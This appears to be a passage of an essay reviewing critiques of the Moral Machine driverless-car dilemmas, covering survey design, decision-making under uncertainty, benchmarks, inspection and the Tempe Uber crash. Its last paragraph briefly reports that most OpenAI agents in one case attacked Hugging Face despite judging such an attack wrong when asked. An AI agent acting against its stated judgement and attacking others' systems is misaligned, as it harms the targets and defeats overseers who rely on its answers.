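Awad and colleagues say they built the website to start a global conversation about the choices cars should make, and they warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants. They add in their supplementary material that they do not endorse valuing some people above others. They also do not think governments must follow public opinion. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences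 in the data. The researchers argue that officials who take this position should expect to defend it if a car ever kills children in such a situation.

LaCroix notes that three of the Moral Machine paper's authors also helped write a proposal to automate moral decisions by aggregating people's answers. The proposal is more ambitious than the paper because it would use a survey of opinion to guide what cars should do.

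### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave people no way to say that age or sex should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this explains much of why respondents appeared to favour discrimination. They asked similar questions of 2,352 people in samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations. Half had to choose between two groups, as on the Moral Machine website, and the others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

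When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. In another study, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that took them into account.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's creators objected to the wording of the answer options. The first two options mentioned killing one group to save another, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral wording. Support for equal treatment was then lower on half of the questions, but most people still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status.

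The creators also had unpublished data from the website, where visitors could set a slider for each factor after the dilemmas. The middle position meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. The preference for high-status people disappeared, and the most common setting for both sex and fitness was equal treatment.

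The two methods therefore agree fairly well about status and sex but still disagree about age, and neither settles the matter. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it, and the visitors were still self-selected. Bigman and Gray had better samples, but their question about age used the wording that made equal treatment look most attractive. A government that wanted to know whether people would accept a car that favours the young would need to survey them again.

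### Driving without certainty

Other critics think the dilemmas misrepresent driving. A visitor to the Moral Machine knew exactly who was in the road and who would die, whereas a real car's sensors give an incomplete and slightly outdated picture. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects cars to use something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for making a series of decisions under uncertainty:

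1. From its current and earlier observations, the software estimates the probability of each possible situation on the road.
2. It estimates what each available action could lead to, now and later, and adds up the rewards or costs assigned to those results.
3. It takes the action with the best expected total, and then updates its estimates using what happened.

Suppose the software calculates a 2% chance that a shape ahead is a person. Engineers have set a penalty of 1 for needless hard braking, because it might cause a rear-end crash, and a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a person. The expected penalty for driving on is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than the penalty for braking, so the car brakes. If they had set the penalty for hitting a person at 40, the expected penalty for driving on would be only 0.8, and the car would not brake.

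These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Roff's argument. The engineers never considered a choice between two victims, yet their figures determined how much risk a pedestrian would bear. Roff thinks choices about such figures matter far more than the trolley problem and wants engineers to make them explicit. Dilemmas would also be of little use for training, because a car would need to practise on hundreds or thousands of them, and somebody would first have to specify the right answer to each.

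Awad and colleagues reply that they simplified the dilemmas on purpose, because a realistic crash has so many causes that people's reactions to it would reveal little about any one principle. They also left out the option of slowing down because it would have let people avoid the choice, though they accept that safe speeds are critically important in practice.

They add that the same moral trade-off exists without the drama. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist must decide how much room to give each. One such decision hardly matters, but over millions of miles these decisions affect who dies. They call this the statistical trolley problem, and give an example in which two programs prevent the same number of deaths:

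| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 (down 81%) | 5 (down 75%) | 20 |
| Program B | 1 (down 99%) | 19 (down 5%) | 20 |

Program A makes both groups much safer, while Program B does almost nothing for cyclists. A regulator cannot tell from the totals which program is fairer. Roff's own account of the engineering supports this reply, because software that weighs risks needs a weight for each one. Awad told Inside Science that robot caregivers may face similar trade-offs between safety, privacy and autonomy. The website's creators admit, however, that answers to its all-or-nothing dilemmas do not solve the statistical problem and are only a starting point for studying it.

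### What engineers would rather discuss

*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a discussion between a law professor and three engineers and computer scientists, takes a practical approach to the subject. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, complains that the trolley problem has distracted people from more urgent questions, such as who decides when a car is safe enough to release. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, points out that learner drivers are taught to slow down on a narrow street in case something appears, so that they never have to choose whom to hit.

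Koopman's team also found that a commonly used computer vision system had trouble detecting people in yellow high-visibility clothing, which most people would expect to make them safer. A dilemma that assumes the car can tell a doctor from an athlete would not reveal such a fault.

The Moral Machine's creators agree that car makers should concentrate on safety, and say this is why social scientists should run the polls. They also argue that rare events can matter, because a single crash in which a car seemed to choose its victim could badly damage public trust. In 2020, the philosopher Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases against the objections that they will never happen and that they address the wrong question.

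Kuipers's view gives this defence some support. He says he would join other pedestrians in trying to ban a car that might deliberately kill him after comparing him with other potential victims. He thinks good driving should make such choices extremely rare, but he clearly cares how a car would make them.

### Whether to train a car for rare accidents

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends disagree with enthusiasts who would program the answer to a dilemma directly into a car. They also reject the common objections that such thought experiments are too unrealistic and that they assume certainty. A thought experiment can easily include uncertainty, such as a switch that works only 80% of the time.

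Basl and Behrends's own objection concerns training data. Much of a driverless car's software learns from examples, so developers influence its behaviour by choosing the examples. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to devote half the training data to unavoidable accidents, while the other wants to leave them out because they are rare and training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving.

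Suppose the first programmer's car would kill 30 people in ordinary driving and one more in a dilemma, where it correctly hits one person to spare five. The second programmer's car would kill 20 people in ordinary driving and all five in the dilemma. The totals are 31 and 25, so someone who concluded from the trolley problem that saving more lives is better should choose the second car, even though it gets the dilemma wrong.

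This is a good argument against copying answers into cars, but thought experiments can still be used to test general principles, as Basl and Behrends intend. The argument also holds only if training for accidents makes ordinary driving worse. Otherwise, the first programmer would be right. Developers could check this by training both versions and comparing them, and an outsider with enough access could repeat the test. Reading the training data would show how much of it dealt with accidents, but not which version was safer.

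### Using people's answers to grade a machine

Some researchers have used dilemmas as benchmarks for machine ethics, measuring how often a system's decisions match most people's. LaCroix argues that this confuses predicting moral opinions with being morally right. A system that matches the majority in 95% of cases has accurately predicted what people think, but the majority may be wrong. Philosophers designed these dilemmas to explore why people's intuitions differ, not to provide correct answers.

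Someone who believes there are no moral facts beyond human opinion could reply that agreement with people is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts that a survey is the right tool for measuring what is socially acceptable, but wants researchers to say that this is what they are measuring. Otherwise, a company could advertise a car as "ethical" because it did well on such a test.

LaCroix goes too far in saying that dilemmas have no right answers by design. Many philosophers think some answers are better than others, even if they can't agree on which. But the argument against benchmarks holds without that claim, because nobody has established the right answers. The Moral Machine's results also differ between countries, so the same car could get a higher grade in one country than in another. The website's creators now accept part of the criticism, and write in their 2020 article that its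 responses are not sufficient on their own to guide the programming of cars.

### Writers who combine dilemmas with inspection

Most of these critics do not propose outside inspection as the alternative. Roff wants engineers and designers to be open about the objectives they give a car. LaCroix, and Basl and Behrends, discuss how to use dilemmas properly and don't call for inspection. Koopman comes closest. American car makers certify their own cars, and he suggests that the public could trust cars more if independent parties confirmed that the cars met safety standards.

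In *Ethics, algorithms and self-driving cars*, Renda (2018) treats the trolley problem as a crime scene. A detective would want to know how the car got into that position, what information it had, how it reached its decision and who was liable. Renda recommends that the law require inspection of the car's "black box", or log of its actions, after an accident.

In one of Renda's examples, a manufacturer might say that its car minimises harm to society when it really minimises the compensation the company would have to pay. The car could then hit some people rather than others because their deaths would cost the company less, and the authorities would have trouble detecting this from outside. Renda also says that observing how a car decides does not settle which criterion it should use. The first recommendation is therefore to avoid the problem where possible, for example by building separate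 lanes and pedestrian bridges.

Joi Ito made a similar connection in a 2016 blog post. He discussed an earlier poll about car dilemmas, by some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, and the idea of training machines to reflect the public's values. He added that the public would need a way to "test and audit the values and behavior of the machines", but did not explain what access this would require.

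Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, have since proposed a similar system, in which polls establish what people expect of cars while regulators monitor how cars perform on real roads and publish the data. Engineers and citizens could then compare the two. Regulators might learn from accident records that a program was shifting risk onto cyclists, but they would need access to the car's design to find out why.

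### What a dilemma could have revealed in Tempe

The Tempe crash supports the critics who say dilemmas distract from checkable facts. An inspector could have discovered before the crash that Uber's software discarded an object's past positions and delayed emergency braking. Someone who only studied dilemmas would have had no reason to look for either fault. The Moral Machine also assumes that a car has correctly identified everyone in its path, which Uber's software failed to do.

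This does not show that the debate about dilemmas made anyone neglect safety. The board blamed Uber's poor safety practices, not the debate, and Awad and colleagues find it highly implausible that car makers would sacrifice safety to pay for ethics research. Journalists and lawmakers may well have spent time on trolley problems that they could have spent on testing rules, but none of the critics measures this.

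One of the Moral Machine's factors, whether a pedestrian is crossing legally, does bear on the crash. Participants tended to give jaywalkers less protection. In effect, so did Uber's software, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The board did not report that anyone at Uber had decided jaywalkers' lives were worth less. A dilemma might have prompted an inspector to ask how the car treated jaywalkers, but the inspector would have needed the design, the logs or a road test to find out.

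Ethicists also need reliable inspections when they use real crashes as examples. LaCroix, relying on a 2018 news report, writes that the software apparently labelled Elaine Herzberg a person at one point, and attributes part of the difficulty to training data. The board's findings contradict the claim about the label and do not address the one about training data.

### Where an inspector's criteria come from

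Inspectors can measure many things about a machine, but they need criteria to decide whether the results are acceptable. Some people would say that only moral argument can supply those criteria.

The board hardly needed a moral theory to judge much of what went wrong in Tempe. Nobody disputes that a car should try to avoid a woman its radar detected more than five seconds earlier. The braking delay is harder to judge, because Uber's engineers meant it to prevent needless hard stops, which can also injure people. The logs record how long the delay lasted, but deciding how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one death takes a moral judgment.

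Other inspections have faced the same problem. New York's hiring law sets no impact ratio at which a tool fails, and Amsterdam had to choose which measure of wrongful suspicion to equalise. More access would not have settled either question.

But in practice, most criteria come from laws, engineering standards and political decisions, and an inspector can apply them without settling any philosophical dispute. Koopman and colleagues mention several existing safety standards for automated cars, and Koopman complains that many developers will not commit to following them. Moral argument is still needed to decide what a standard should require and to challenge a bad one. Polls can show whether the public would accept the result, provided the wording of the question has not produced the answer.

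### Putting the dilemmas to language models

In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto gave Moral Machine scenarios to four language models, all now old, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to be more uncompromising than people, and two departed from human preferences in other ways.

This is black-box testing, and it has the usual limits. The model answers written questions in which every outcome is certain. Its answers don't show how a car would behave under its control, because the car would first have to recognise the people and estimate the risks.

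A model's agreement with human preferences may also mean less than it seems to, because the Moral Machine's results have been public since 2018 and the model may have learned them from its training data. With an open model like Olmo, an inspector could search the training data for the paper and articles about it. If any of these turned up, the inspector could test the model on unpublished dilemmas.

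A model can also give a sound moral judgement and then act against it, as most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. An inspector who had only asked the agents beforehand whether such an attack would be wrong might well have received the correct answer.
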